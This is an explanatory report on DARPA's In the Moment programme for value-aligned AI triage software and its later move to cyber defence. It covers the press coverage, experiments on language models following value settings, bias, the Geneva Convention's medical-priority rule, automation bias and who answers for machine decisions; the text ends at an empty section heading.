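# Criticism and press coverage of DARPA's In the Moment research on AI triage

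## What DARPA proposed and how the press reported it

In the Moment (ITM) is a research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency. It concerns software for making decisions when experts disagree about the right answer. DARPA announced the programme in March 2022 and chose medical triage as the first test. Researchers measure how trusted medics set priorities, build software that sets them in a similar way, and ask other medics whether they would hand decisions over to it. Much of the press coverage has concerned DARPA's requirement that the software decide without a person approving or supervising each decision, which DARPA calls "human off the loop".

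### Triage, and why experts disagree about it

Triage means sorting casualties to decide whom to treat first when there is not enough care for everyone at once. In its 14 March 2022 call for research proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA defined military triage as medics ranking casualties by the tactical situation, the mission and the available resources. The order therefore does not depend on wounds alone, and a unit that must move in ten minutes could reasonably rank the same casualties differently from a unit parked beside a hospital.

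Medics sometimes disagree because they have too little information or do not know how a patient will respond, and better data would narrow those gaps. DARPA also listed two sources of disagreement that data cannot remove: uncertainty about how to value outcomes that everyone can foresee, and conflict between core values. *ALIGN (2025)*, a paper on steering language models towards chosen priorities, describes a case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment. Software set to give weight to moral desert treated the second person first, giving greater "moral merit" as the reason. A medic who thinks guilt should not affect treatment would reject that reason while accepting every fact in the case.

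Researchers have tried to name these differences. The triage dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which draws on earlier literature and interviews with triage experts, covers six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. ITM's own evaluation team used four different attributes in slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*: how much weight a medic gives to a casualty's moral responsibility for the situation, how far the medic favours members of the same military unit, how much weight the medic gives to personal safety, and whether the medic stays with current patients or searches for more.

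### What DARPA asked for

Developers usually test software against an answer key, or ground truth. Triage of this kind has none, so DARPA borrowed a method from medical imaging, described in its announcement of 3 March 2022, *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts*. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, but evaluators can rate software as comparable to a human if the line it draws falls within the spread of lines drawn by experts. Matt Turek, ITM's first programme manager, proposed to evaluate decisions the same way.

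The procedure starts with a small pool of trusted medics, perhaps three to five, who answer questions about hard scenarios. Most questions force a choice between a few options. Researchers infer each medic's attributes, such as aversion to risk, from the answers and plot them as a distribution. The software then answers the same questions, and researchers place it on the same plot. An alignment score, notionally from 0 to 1, measures how close it is to the medics. DARPA did not expect the medics to agree. In the first phase, the software had to match the largest cluster of medics, and in the second, a single medic.

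DARPA divided the work into four strands and named the teams in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (June 2023).

| Strand | Task | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker characterisation | Measure the attributes of trusted medics and compute the alignment score | Raytheon BBN Technologies; Soar Technology |
| Human-aligned algorithms | Build software that expresses those attributes | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
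| Evaluation | Test whether triage professionals would delegate to the software | CACI International |
| Policy and practice | Advise on ethics, law and defence policy; draft a certification model | University of Maryland Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security; Institute for Defense Analyses |

The plan gave 24 months to triage in small units far from hospitals, then 18 months to mass-casualty events, which overwhelm the medical help at hand. A third phase of 12 months depended on funding, and a government partner would choose its domain. The program used "trust" narrowly throughout to mean a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to software, a definition Turek (2024) restated in the conference abstract *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*. To measure trust, evaluators would show triage professionals sets of decisions without revealing who or what had made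 them, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to. The first target was a 60% preference for aligned software over a baseline version with no knowledge of the medics' attributes. The target for the second phase is 85% in DARPA's table of metrics but 80% in the accompanying text.

It is hard to tell from the solicitation how close this research was to battlefield use. The document opens by inviting research that supports "building, evaluating, and fielding" software that can make human-off-the-loop decisions. DARPA ruled out approaches that need a human in the loop (approving decisions) or on the loop (supervising, with the power to step in) to make the difficult choices, both in the programme's own tests and in operational use. It wanted the policy team to recommend changes to defence policy that would make the best use of the technology. Prospective government users were to attend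 demonstrations at the end of each phase, which DARPA called Kobayashi Maru events, after the unwinnable test in *Star Trek*.

In the same document DARPA called ITM a basic research programme. It expected unclassified work, planned no limits on publication, and excluded hardware and sensors. It also excluded direct work on two applications that it had given as examples of long-term needs to explain why the research mattered. One was a fully autonomous triage decision-maker, modelled on a chosen group of experts, for small units whose members have little medical training. The other was a system for a combat support hospital, tuned to the senior doctor in command.

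These two descriptions are less contradictory than they look. The contractors were to produce attribute measures, algorithms and test results, which someone else might later use to build a device. DARPA also had a research reason for removing the human. It wanted to find the limits of its framework, and a person correcting the software would presumably hide some of them. That explains removing the human from the tests, but not why DARPA also excluded approaches that would keep a person involved in operational use. "Basic research" is a fair label for the stage the work had reached in 2022, though its stated purpose was still fielding.

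DARPA's later statements allowed for more human involvement but still included full autonomy. In June 2023, DARPA reported that Turek expected the work to support both fully automated and semi-automated decisions, "where humans can choose to override the algorithm". Patrick Shafto was managing the programme by 2024, when DARPA's page for its podcast episode *When Should Machines Decide?* still described algorithms that people would trust to make decisions independently, especially in battlefield triage.

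### The press coverage, 2022 to 2026

On 4 March 2022, the day after the announcement, the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems ran a short item by Daigle (2022), *AI effort from DARPA seeks to enhance decision-making during military ops*, which followed DARPA's release closely, including its comparison with medical imaging. On 29 March, about two weeks after the solicitation appeared, the Washington Post published a report by Pranshu Verma, *The military wants AI to replace human decision-making in battle* (2022), with "replace" in the headline where Daigle's had "enhance".

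This comparison uses the Post's headline and the solicitation, not the article's text. On "replace", the headline is closer to DARPA's wording than Daigle's is, because DARPA asked for software that takes over decisions, with nobody approving or supervising them. The word fits DARPA's hospital example better than its small-unit example. In the hospital, the software would stand in for a trained trauma surgeon. In the small unit, it would stand in for soldiers with limited medical training and imitate the judgment of more experienced people.

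The headline's phrase "in battle" went further than the programme itself. Both planned domains were medical, and neither involved choosing targets or firing weapons, though someone who read only the headline could easily think otherwise. DARPA had partly invited this broader reading. Its announcement began with military operations "from combat, to medical triage, to disaster relief", and its first illustration was of two seasoned leaders making different tactical decisions on a battlefield. In the solicitation, DARPA favoured theories of decision-making that would carry over to other important defence domains. Triage was the test case for a method with wider military uses, so the headline describes DARPA's ambition more accurately than the work it was about to fund.

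Proto (2022), a medical magazine, covered the programme at greater length that November. It reported the human-off-the-loop requirement, which it explained as complete autonomy, and interviewed Turek, who said DARPA picked triage "because it's challenging". Michael Pinsky, a professor of critical care medicine at the University of Pittsburgh who was outside the programme, argued that machine learning suits triage because triage is a form of prediction from past data. He was speaking of medical AI in general, and cited a project that uses heart rate and other vital signs to predict which emergency patients will stay stable, with 80% accuracy. Proto also included objections from the legal scholar Sara Gerke about opaque models and medics' freedom to disagree with them.

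Pinsky's examples show how easy it is to confuse two problems. Whether a patient will stay stable is a factual question, and doctors learn the answer a few hours later. ITM deals with what remains in dispute once the medical facts are known. Proto wrote that the ITM systems must also reliably assess the health of wounded soldiers, but DARPA had placed sensing and perception out of scope and arranged to give the software its information about each scenario in computer-readable form. Finding casualties and assessing their injuries is the aim of the separate DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year prize contest for robots, sensors and algorithms, while ITM concerns whom to treat first once that information is available. DARPA (2025) reported on the second year of the Triage Challenge in November 2025.

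When DARPA named its contractors in June 2023, Army Technology largely restated the release, with one small but important change. DARPA's sentence about overriding the algorithm can be read to mean that people can override it only in the semi-automated version. Army Technology wrote that humans have "the option to veto the algorithm" in both versions, which makes the programme sound more cautious than DARPA's wording necessarily implies. The article quoted Turek and no outside critic.

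Coverage picked up again in 2026, this time in Britain. On 26 March the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the UK defence ministry, published *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. It described trials held in October 2025 in Colchester and at Brize Norton, in which medics judged decisions by an AI set to match or oppose their priorities. Dstl called ITM a "fundamental research program". Under the government definition that DARPA quoted in its solicitation, fundamental research includes applied work, provided that researchers ordinarily publish the results.

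The British reports differed over the same choice of words as the American headlines had four years earlier. Defence Online (2026) discussed what it would take for medics to delegate critical triage decisions "to autonomous systems". The headline of Langford's UK Defence Journal article, *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, presented the software as an aid, but the article's first sentence was about delegating life-and-death choices to AI. Langford's only quotation came from a Dstl specialist. Apart from the Post's article, the fullest independent comment in this coverage is still Proto's, made before the contractors had begun work.

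### The move to cybersecurity

By the time of the British reports, part of the programme had moved beyond medicine. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (January 2026), the contractor Kitware wrote that Phase 1 had dealt with medical triage and that Phase 2 extends the work to cybersecurity. The 2022 plan had assigned mass-casualty triage to Phase 2. An undated Kitware page, *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, dates the start of Phase 2 to April 2025. Kitware explained the choice of cybersecurity by its trade-offs between confidentiality (keeping data from unauthorised people), integrity (protecting data from tampering) and availability (keeping services running for legitimate users). It did not explain why cybersecurity replaced mass-casualty triage. DARPA does not appear to have published an account of the change, so this report relies on Kitware's.

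A paper from Kitware shows what the new work involves. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, built software that defends a simulated computer network of 16 to 61 machines. Suppose an attacker has broken into a server. Restoring it from a clean copy interrupts the service, while leaving it running risks a leak, and operators may differ over which is worse. The software's trained policy gives every possible action a probability. A second policy assigns probabilities by how well each action serves the operator's chosen priority. The software acts on a mixture of the two:

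(1 − α) × trained policy + α × priority policy

Here α ranges from 0, where the operator's priority has no effect, to 1, where it is the only factor. In the adaptive version, the software switches between the two policies as the attack develops. Mujtaba and colleagues found that switching improved alignment considerably while preserving the network's core defence.

This paper uses "alignment" differently from the triage plan, where it meant resemblance to particular trusted people, whose attributes researchers first had to discover. Here it measures how much damage the software prevents on servers linked to a stated priority. This is easier to score, but it leaves out the pool of disagreeing experts that ITM began with.

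The human-off-the-loop requirement remained after the move. Kitware describes Phase 2 as "enabling human-off-the-loop delegation to AI in high-stakes domains". But in January 2026 it wrote that its software supports human judgment and does not override it, and that ITM technologies help ensure that AI enhances human expertise "rather than replace it". Kitware said the new target was to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% to 85%. DARPA's 2022 measure was narrower. It tracked how often professionals preferred aligned software to the baseline version, so the score could be high even if a medic would rather delegate to neither.

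ITM's research still included triage. The British trials, held six months after Phase 2 began, used simulated mass-casualty scenarios, which the original plan had reserved for that phase. In their slides, McVay and colleagues listed cyber defence as a possible future direction, alongside medical uses such as an emergency back-up for medics.

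## Bias, and whose values the software would apply

Software that ranks casualties could misjudge some groups of patients more often than others, even if it made fewer mistakes overall. Better data might fix that problem. The software could also get every medical fact right and still rank people by values that the patients, the medic or the law would reject, and more data would not settle whose values it should use.

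### Unequal error

In *War and Technology*, a book chapter on military AI, the military ethicist Shannon French argued that the kind of error a machine makes matters as well as the number. She called it tempting but possibly misguided to decide whether to trust a machine by comparing its error rate with a human's, as people often do. Her example was a triage system that makes fewer errors than medics but consistently underestimates the survival chances of a particular gender or race, and she concluded that deploying it would be unethical. The chapter discusses military triage software in general, and its main text does not mention ITM. AI and Faith's shorter version, also titled *War and Technology*, keeps the example and describes French as an adviser to US defence and intelligence agencies.

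A lower overall error rate can hide a higher error rate for one group. Suppose medics sort 100 casualties, 20 of whom belong to one ethnic group. The medics misjudge 3 of those 20 and 12 of the other 80, which is 15% of each group. Software misjudges only 10 of the same casualties, but 8 of them are in the group of 20. The overall error rate falls from 15% to 10%, but the rate for the group of 20 rises to 40% while the rate for everyone else falls to 2.5%.

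Someone who cares only about the total could defend the software, since it misjudges five fewer people. Rejecting it requires the further premise that an identifiable group should not face extra risk so that others face less. Most people would probably accept that for race, but they might hesitate over a group defined by a rare injury, where uneven accuracy may only reflect how hard the injury is to assess. The direction of the errors also matters, because the eight might die untreated if the software wrongly judged them to be beyond saving, whereas other people would wait longer if it wrongly judged them urgent.

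French also worried about errors that no reasonable person would make. Her child's summer camp used facial recognition to pick out photographs for parents. Of the six pictures it flagged for her, four were right, one showed a child who looked nothing like hers, and one had no children in it. She found 61 pictures of her child by eye. She called this case study unscientific, and it is weak evidence about triage software, but it illustrates a practical difficulty. Medics know roughly how a tired colleague goes wrong and can watch for it, but they don't know what mistakes to expect from a machine.

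She describes a controlled experiment that is better evidence. Researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf but no husky stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. Too many of the graduate students who saw its results trusted it, although all had taken a machine learning course, and they lost that trust only when the researchers explained what it had learned.

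This may apply only partly to ITM. Its software receives the facts of each scenario ready-made, so many errors about who can survive would arise before ITM's algorithms ran. However, the contractors built decision-makers on general-purpose language models, which can pick up stereotypes from their training text. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* acknowledges this risk and says that the work did not fully explore it. *ALIGN* leaves the matter to future research and adds that users can swap the underlying model, which could reduce the bias or make it worse.

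Testing for bias is harder when experts don't agree on a right answer, because nobody can calculate an error rate. Evaluators could still present the same casualty twice, changing only race or sex, and count how often the ranking changes. Neither paper reports such a test.

### A small pool and six attributes

ITM takes its values from its pool of three to five trusted medics, who may disagree with one another. In DARPA's example of software for small units, a group like this would become the standard to "emulate and operationalize across the entire force".

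Recording the medics' disagreement is more honest than pretending they share one view, but the software must still rank somebody first. If three out of five medics think alike and the software follows the largest cluster, as in Phase 1, the other two have no influence on its choice. A small pool can also misrepresent the profession. Suppose 60% of an army's medics would ignore a casualty's guilt and 40% would count it. A random pool of five would contain a majority for counting guilt about 32% of the time. DARPA did not propose random selection, so whoever picks the trusted medics would influence the result more than chance would. The pool's definition also limits it to experts in the field, which leaves out most of the people the software would rank.

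Cognitive scientists wrote the 62 scenarios in the contractors' triage dataset, each with a background, a question and a choice of answers. According to *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, the scientist who wrote each scenario labelled its answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

| Attribute | What a high setting favours | Scenarios |
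|---|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Following the rule even when an exception looks better | 3 |
| Fairness | Valuing nobody more for their group, identity or past actions | 6 |
| Risk aversion | A narrower range of outcomes, even at some cost to the average | 8 |
| Continuing care | Staying with the current patient | 12 |
| Moral desert | Patients with more moral merit, such as people hurt while helping others | 12 |
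| Utilitarianism | The best total outcome, even if some patients go without | 21 |

The labels record what researchers think each attribute implies, so a high score on this dataset shows that a model followed a definition, not that it resembles the medics in a reference pool. The selection of attributes is also a choice, and none of the six concerns what the patient wants, for example. French quotes the writer Cathy O'Neil on this point, who says that deciding which data to use and which to leave out is a moral decision.

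High fairness and high moral desert also conflict, because high moral desert requires the medic to value a patient more for past actions and high fairness forbids it.

### The thief and the Geneva rule

*ALIGN* describes the injuries of the thief mentioned earlier as "objectively more serious" than the other patient's, and the baseline software treated the thief first for that reason. Under the high moral desert setting, it treated the other patient first. The instructions for that setting were to favour patients with moral merit, and they allowed the software to hold resources back from people hurt during "nefarious activities". By following these instructions, the software put merit ahead of a clear difference in medical need.

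Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention permits priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross summarises the rule in its casebook: "Only medical reasons and not nationality authorize priority in treatment." The Conventions apply to armed conflict, so they would not decide the treatment of an ordinary thief in peacetime. But the instructions placed the software in a "military medical context", where an equivalent case would be a captured enemy lying beside the soldier he shot. If the prisoner has the worse wounds, Article 12 favours treating him first, while the high moral desert setting favours the soldier.

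Comparable injuries make a harder case, because someone must be treated first and medical reasons favour neither patient. Article 12 could be read as leaving the choice to the medic, but a stricter reading seems better. An ICRC glossary entry supports the stricter reading, since it allows "no distinction among them founded on any grounds other than medical ones", and guilt and nationality are not medical grounds even when injuries are comparable. Under this reading, a medic could treat whoever is nearest or draw lots, but could not choose the more deserving patient. The looser reading would let medics favour their own side whenever two wounds looked alike, which is common under fire.

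In one such tie in the dataset, an ambulance crew has loaded a wounded man and then learns that he is an armed robber, and that the shop clerk he shot is inside in equally serious condition. The ambulance has room for one. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, a model set to high continuing care kept the robber aboard and added that judging a patient's worthiness was inappropriate. That choice is compatible with the strict reading because it depends on who was already receiving care, but unloading the robber as a punishment would not be.

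Favouring one's own side raises the same legal problem. A document in the ICRC casebook describes preferential treatment for "people of the same allegiance" as a direct violation of the right to health. Yet the attributes that ITM's evaluation team measured included favouring members of the same unit, and the British trials of October 2025 used both merit and affiliation.

Measuring these attributes breaks no law, since nobody in a simulated scenario goes untreated. Researchers may also need to know that some medics favour their own unit, if only to train them out of it. The problem would arise if the software were fielded. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study funded through ITM, defines high fairness as treating people solely by medical need and urgency, which is close to what Article 12 requires. Its definition of low fairness includes favouring members of one's own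 unit and people of high social status. The study's twelve settings therefore include both a legal duty and its opposite.

The designers could deal with this by applying the law first and using attributes only to choose among the lawful options. DARPA's plan allowed for that, because the policy team was to help select documents on defence policy and rules of engagement for the software to draw on. The moral desert instructions published in *ALIGN* contain no such legal limit, only a requirement that the model stay within reliable medical guidance.

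Human practice has this tension too. DARPA took its definition of triage from a military surgery course, and that definition lets the tactical situation and the mission affect the order of treatment. Neither seems to be an urgent medical reason. French does not use Article 12 to criticize ITM. She quotes a remark that medics must follow international law on treating casualties, but the passage is about moral injury, the lasting harm of taking part in what one believes is wrong.

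### Whether explicit values answer the objections

DARPA's case for ITM begins with self-driving cars. Developers set a car's risk tolerance during training, without input from the driver, who then has no independent way to compare it with their own. DARPA wanted to describe decision-makers by attributes that people can understand, such as sensitivity to risk, so that users could pick one suited to the situation. It also hoped that service members might one day tune the software by answering questions.

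DARPA could have made this argument more strongly. Medics already disagree about guilt, loyalty and risk, and a wounded soldier cannot know which kind of medic will arrive. Armies do not routinely measure these differences, so they can hardly correct them. A commander or lawyer can inspect a software setting labelled "high moral desert", compare it with the alternatives and forbid it. Critics can object to the software's choice in the thief example because the contractors named the value, published the instructions and displayed the result beside the baseline's.

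Software without explicit attributes would not be neutral either. Chen and colleagues gave language models triage scenarios with no instruction about values. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose the answer labelled "high" 85.5% of the time. The larger of two versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, did so 82% of the time, and the smaller did so 61% of the time. Removing the explicit attributes would leave these tendencies in place and make them harder to see.

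The reply is a weak answer to unequal error, though. A high fairness setting shows the user what the software is supposed to do, but not whether it underestimates one group's chances of survival. In another case, Chen and colleagues set the software to high continuing care and described one patient as already prepared for complex surgery. The software left that fact out of its list of relevant information, so it could not apply the value. Reviewers found the omission by checking the software's written steps against the facts of the case. Those steps are an advantage over a medic's unrecorded judgment, but the setting alone would not have revealed the error.

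The reply is stronger on the choice of values, if the software follows its settings. Two papers from 2025 tested whether it does. *ALIGN* used the 62 scenarios and counted how often the software chose the answer matching a high or low target. The baseline gave the same answer whatever the target, so it scored about 50%. *ALIGN* also tested four language models given written instructions describing the attribute, and two sizes of Kaleido, a model built to assess how relevant a value is to an action and whether the action supports it.

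| Model | Baseline, mean % | Aligned, mean % | Aligned, fairness % | Aligned, moral desert % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.0 | 65.7 | 58.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.0 | 75.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.6 | 74.1 | 83.3 | 66.7 |
| Kaleido-L | none | 80.7 | 50.0 | 87.5 |
| Kaleido-XXL | none | 82.6 | 50.0 | 87.5 |

The settings clearly had an effect. Kaleido, which had the best averages, followed moral desert 87.5% of the time. But on fairness, the attribute nearest to the Geneva rule, it did no better than software that ignored the setting. The fairness result rests on only six scenarios, each with a high and a low target, so a single answer moves the score by about eight points. *ALIGN* also tested one attribute at a time and did not link the scores to any clinical outcome.

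Chen and colleagues found the original dataset too small and reported "frequent alignment errors" in it. They revised the scenarios, expanded the set to 200 and had people verify the examples. Their method has a language model list the options and the relevant facts, weight each fact by the chosen value, discard low-weight facts, and pick the option with the highest total. With this method, GPT-4o matched high targets 90.5% of the time and low targets 68.0%. When the researchers only told GPT-4o which value to follow, it matched high targets 88% of the time and low targets 22%.

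The low figures matter because a user would refuse a value by setting it low. In *ALIGN*, the low moral desert instructions let the software decide by medical urgency instead of conduct. If a model ignores low settings a third of the time, a commander who has switched merit off cannot be sure that it is off. This failure is not always bad, because a low fairness target tells the software to favour friends and high-status patients, and a model that ignores it may behave better than one that complies. The 68% is an average over all six attributes, so it does not show how often the software kept rewarding merit against instructions. Newer models may follow settings more closely, although in this study GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, had the largest built-in lean.

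Even software that followed its instructions perfectly would change how widely one set of values is applied. A medic who gives weight to guilt affects only their own patients, but software tuned to a few medics could apply the same preference in every unit that uses it. Software would also make it easier to prohibit weighing guilt, since an army could remove the moral desert setting from every copy at once but would have to retrain its medics one by one. Whoever controls the software would make that decision, and casualties would have no more say in it than they have in the choice of medic today.

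## Who answers for the decision, and whether medics would defer to the machine

When a medic treats one casualty first and another dies waiting, investigators can ask the medic why. If software set the order, they have to ask who chose to rely on it, who set its priorities, and whether anyone at the scene could have refused to follow it. Critics of AI triage worry that nobody would answer for such a death, and that the people present would defer to the machine when they ought to overrule it. DARPA's replies are more convincing for a hospital than for a small unit in the field.

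### Room to disagree

Sara Gerke, a law professor who studies AI in health care, discussed ITM in a 2022 interview with Proto. She accepted that a model whose reasoning people cannot follow might be all right for some uses, but she wanted one they could understand for organ transplants or trauma triage, where saving one patient can mean losing another. She warned that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own or another person's judgment, can be particularly common in emergencies. She also asked whether the military would require people to follow the tool's decisions when they disagreed.

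Writing about military triage software in general, French similarly asks what "healthy dissent" would look like once software gives advice or orders. In one of her examples, from Somalia in 1992, Colonel Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three enemy tanks, and their turrets turned towards his unit as it approached. His superiors and his own troops urged him to fire. He refused, and Somali children who had been playing in the abandoned tanks climbed out. French asks readers to imagine the added pressure if a targeting system had also marked the tanks as urgent targets. The example explains why an army would want people who can resist a confident recommendation, although a single case can't show how often hesitation helps.

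She calls it unacceptable for a system to lock people out when it fails, citing the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots could not take back control from the automation.

ITM's human-off-the-loop requirement does not go quite that far, because DARPA did not ask contractors to prevent a person from intervening. The software can select a casualty but cannot apply a tourniquet, so a person has to carry out the decision and could treat someone else first. Gerke's question therefore still matters with nobody in the loop, because whoever gives the treatment needs to know whether refusing counts as disobedience. DARPA did not settle this in the solicitation. French would probably want more than the ability to refuse, since she ends her chapter by insisting on a human in the loop for decisions about who lives and dies.

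Kitware's software partly provides the interpretable model Gerke wants. Kitware says a language model rates how well each option reflects each attribute and writes out its reasons, and a distance formula then picks the option closest to the target. Anyone can check the formula, but the ratings are harder to check because the model's stated reasons may not describe how it produced them. If nobody reviews decisions as they happen, the explanations would mostly help investigators afterwards.

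### How readily people defer

French's figures for automation bias come from older aviation experiments, which she quotes from a summary by the engineer M.L. Cummings. In one, commercial pilots planned routes with software that sometimes recommended poor ones. When the situation was uncertain, 40% of the pilots who received a computer-generated plan reasoned less or not at all and deferred to the faulty recommendation, although they had tools for exploring alternatives. In another, software replanned a military flight by weighing time to targets, threats and fuel. A person could always improve its route significantly, but participants tended to accept it without question.

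Planning a route is very different from sorting casualties, and a medic can at least see the patient. French also cites a medical study with a more mixed result. Senior professionals were much more likely to trust their own judgment than the AI's advice, while less experienced doctors tended to doubt themselves and defer. This is a concern for ITM because DARPA's small-unit example is meant for personnel with limited medical training, who have the most to gain from good advice but are probably the least able to recognise when it is wrong.

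The usual remedy is to keep a clinician in charge. The review *Artificial intelligence in trauma care* (Bignami, Berdini and Bellini, 2026) lists automation bias among the major barriers to clinical use and repeats recommendations that clinicians keep the final say. It cites no experiment showing that this overcomes the bias. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and DARPA's first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI), is sceptical of the remedy. In the podcast *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024), she recalled criticising the "slap a human on it" solution because people so often defer to computers.

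A supervising medic might add little to the software's accuracy. In a made-up example, software misjudges 10 of 100 casualties in cases that have a right answer, and the medic misses 4 of those errors. If the medic also wrongly overrules 5 of the 90 sound decisions, the total is 9 errors, only one fewer than the software would make alone. A more alert medic would do much better, so the value of human supervision depends on training and working conditions as well as formal authority.

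If no human can overrule the software, automation bias can't distort individual triage decisions, but it can still distort the commander's earlier decision to delegate them. A commander who wrongly trusts the software is exposed to all its mistakes until somebody notices, rather than the single mistake a medic makes by wrongly accepting one recommendation. However, the commander has time to study test results before there are casualties, which a medic under fire does not. Removing the human therefore doesn't obviously make automation bias a worse problem, provided the commander has good evidence and is free to reject the software.

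DARPA is also studying automation bias in another programme, Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions. Crootof described its researchers as looking for "useful speed bumps" that would make people think more critically when they talk to language models, without annoying them so much that they give up. In July 2024 she said the researchers had no answer yet.

### Whether delegation would spare medics

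One argument for delegating triage decisions to AI is that it could protect medics from moral injury, the lasting harm of acting against one's conscience. French accepts that this might happen in theory, but she quotes Sara Gaines at length and shares her doubts. Gaines argues that medics are loyal both to the military and to their patients, so a medic who obeys an order to leave a casualty untreated fails as a carer. Medics who lose faith in their own judgment as a result may hesitate over the next decision, which makes casualties wait longer.

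Gaines does not think accurate software would remove the danger. Survivors often feel guilty about decisions they believe they could have made differently, even when they had no other option. Unless the medic fully agrees with the software, the two loyalties still conflict. French adds that medics might wonder afterward whether they should have overridden the software.

ITM partly addresses this, since it aims to produce software whose priorities the medic shares. Tuning it to a single person, as DARPA planned for Phase 2, should reduce the disagreements Gaines has in mind. But the medic Gaines describes is also divided between two duties, and software that faithfully copied that medic's priorities would make choices the medic already finds hard to live with. French's worry about overriding mostly disappears if the medic cannot override the software, though the medic might then regret delegating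 at all. Neither writer presents data from medics who have used such software, and ITM's delegation targets would not measure how medics felt months later.

### Who is responsible

Elke Schwarz's objection, which French also quotes, is about military technology in general. She writes that a "moral vacuum" opens when technology has determined that some harm is permissible and the harm becomes "no one's responsibility". Her example is the signature strike, in which algorithms classify a person as a terrorist or not based on his pattern of life, and nobody can easily verify the result. She says the vacuum arises where law and existing moral guides give no clear answer, and argues that this is exactly where responsibility lies.

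ITM studies a similar problem, decisions with no agreed right answer. Triage differs from a strike because the software does not cause the wounds, but somebody should still be able to defend the choice to leave one person to die in order to treat another.

Moral outsourcing is a related but different problem. It means treating a choice people made as the machine's, so that blame shifts away from them. The phrase is usually credited to the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, but The New Republic finds a similar warning in an essay the social critic Lewis Mumford wrote some sixty years ago. In the same article, the philosopher Jeremy Davis imagines a soldier explaining that he killed someone "because the computer told me to". Davis was discussing ASIMOV, a separate DARPA programme on ethical standards for autonomous weapons. None of the critics discussed here has applied the phrase "moral outsourcing"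 to ITM.

In moral outsourcing, a responsible person exists but avoids blame, so naming that person in advance would help. Schwarz's problem is harder to solve, because naming someone on a form does not ensure that anyone considered the decision.

In its field-hospital example, DARPA wrote that the senior doctor in command "would likely be held responsible" for decisions made there, including those of an autonomous system. It therefore wanted the software to match that doctor closely, and planned an interactive tuning process between the two before operational use. This is a reasonable answer to moral outsourcing, because commanders are already responsible for staff decisions they never see, and this doctor would have personally shaped the software's priorities.

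This only partly answers Schwarz. A surgeon on the commander's staff also answers for a bad decision and can object to a bad order, but software can do neither, so fewer people carry the responsibility. "Likely" also makes this a prediction about who would be blamed, and DARPA did not propose a rule. A commander could argue that the software scored high on alignment but then departed from their judgment in a situation the tuning never covered.

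The small-unit example has no one in an equivalent role. The experts whose judgment the software copies never see the casualty, and the soldier using it has little medical training. Crootof told Frazier and colleagues that DARPA's staff bear no legal liability for what others do with its technology, and shouldn't, because DARPA does not control how anyone deploys it. She thinks their responsibility is moral. Bignami and colleagues describe a similar gap in civilian trauma care, where current rules do not make clear whether the clinician, the institution or the developer answers when software contributes to an error. Each can have a fair reason to hold another responsible. The officer who approves the software for use seems the best person to answer for it, but someone would have to put that duty in writing.

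### DARPA's ethics process

The draft certification model would be a natural place to address who answers for a triage decision and whether medics would defer to the software. DARPA asked the policy team for a model that could help determine who would benefit from triage software and when adopting it would be appropriate. For any criterion it listed, such as "performance," the team also had to recommend a way to measure it. The team was also to give guidance on ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI), hold two outreach events in each phase, and lead what DARPA calls DevEthOps, a practice of testing the legal, moral and ethical implications of design choices as developers make them.

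DARPA barred the evaluation contractor from also building the software, to prevent a conflict of interest. The policy team's own duties are in tension, because it advises on ethical limits and also recommends how defence policy could change to make the best use of the technology.

French sees DARPA's growing requirements for continuing ethics reviews as a hopeful sign and says they are more than box-ticking, but she also criticises the US military's habit of treating every possible advance as an urgent upgrade. Crootof gave Frazier and colleagues a favourable example from an earlier DARPA programme, which she had served as an outside adviser. DARPA had planned to follow the ethics group's suggestions on one track and not on another, but it dropped the comparison because the contractors wanted to adopt the suggestions as good engineering. The contractor that adopted the most suggestions was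 the only one to meet every technical goal.

That is one participant's account of one programme, and a stronger contractor may have been better at using advice. It also concerns suggestions that improved the product, whereas a recommendation to keep a person in the loop would conflict with ITM's basic design. Crootof describes a process that ends in recommendations, with no mention of a veto.

Little of ITM's own ethics work is public. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024), a podcast page, presents ITM as one of three programmes with ethics advice built in, and advisers from both policy contractors appeared in DARPA's later episode on ITM. Neither DARPA nor those contractors appear to have published the ethics panels' advice or a draft of the certification model. The draft was due around October 2026 if Phase 2 kept to its planned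 18 months from April 2025, but the contract only required the team to deliver it to the government.

Turek told Proto that the teams could publish "without any restrictions", but the solicitation let DARPA restrict publication if results were likely to disclose the performance of military systems. The technical teams have published freely, and Kitware counts 60 ITM-related papers with its university partners. Outsiders can therefore examine the algorithms far more easily than the ethical advice about using them.

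### What disaster-medicine experts told DARPA

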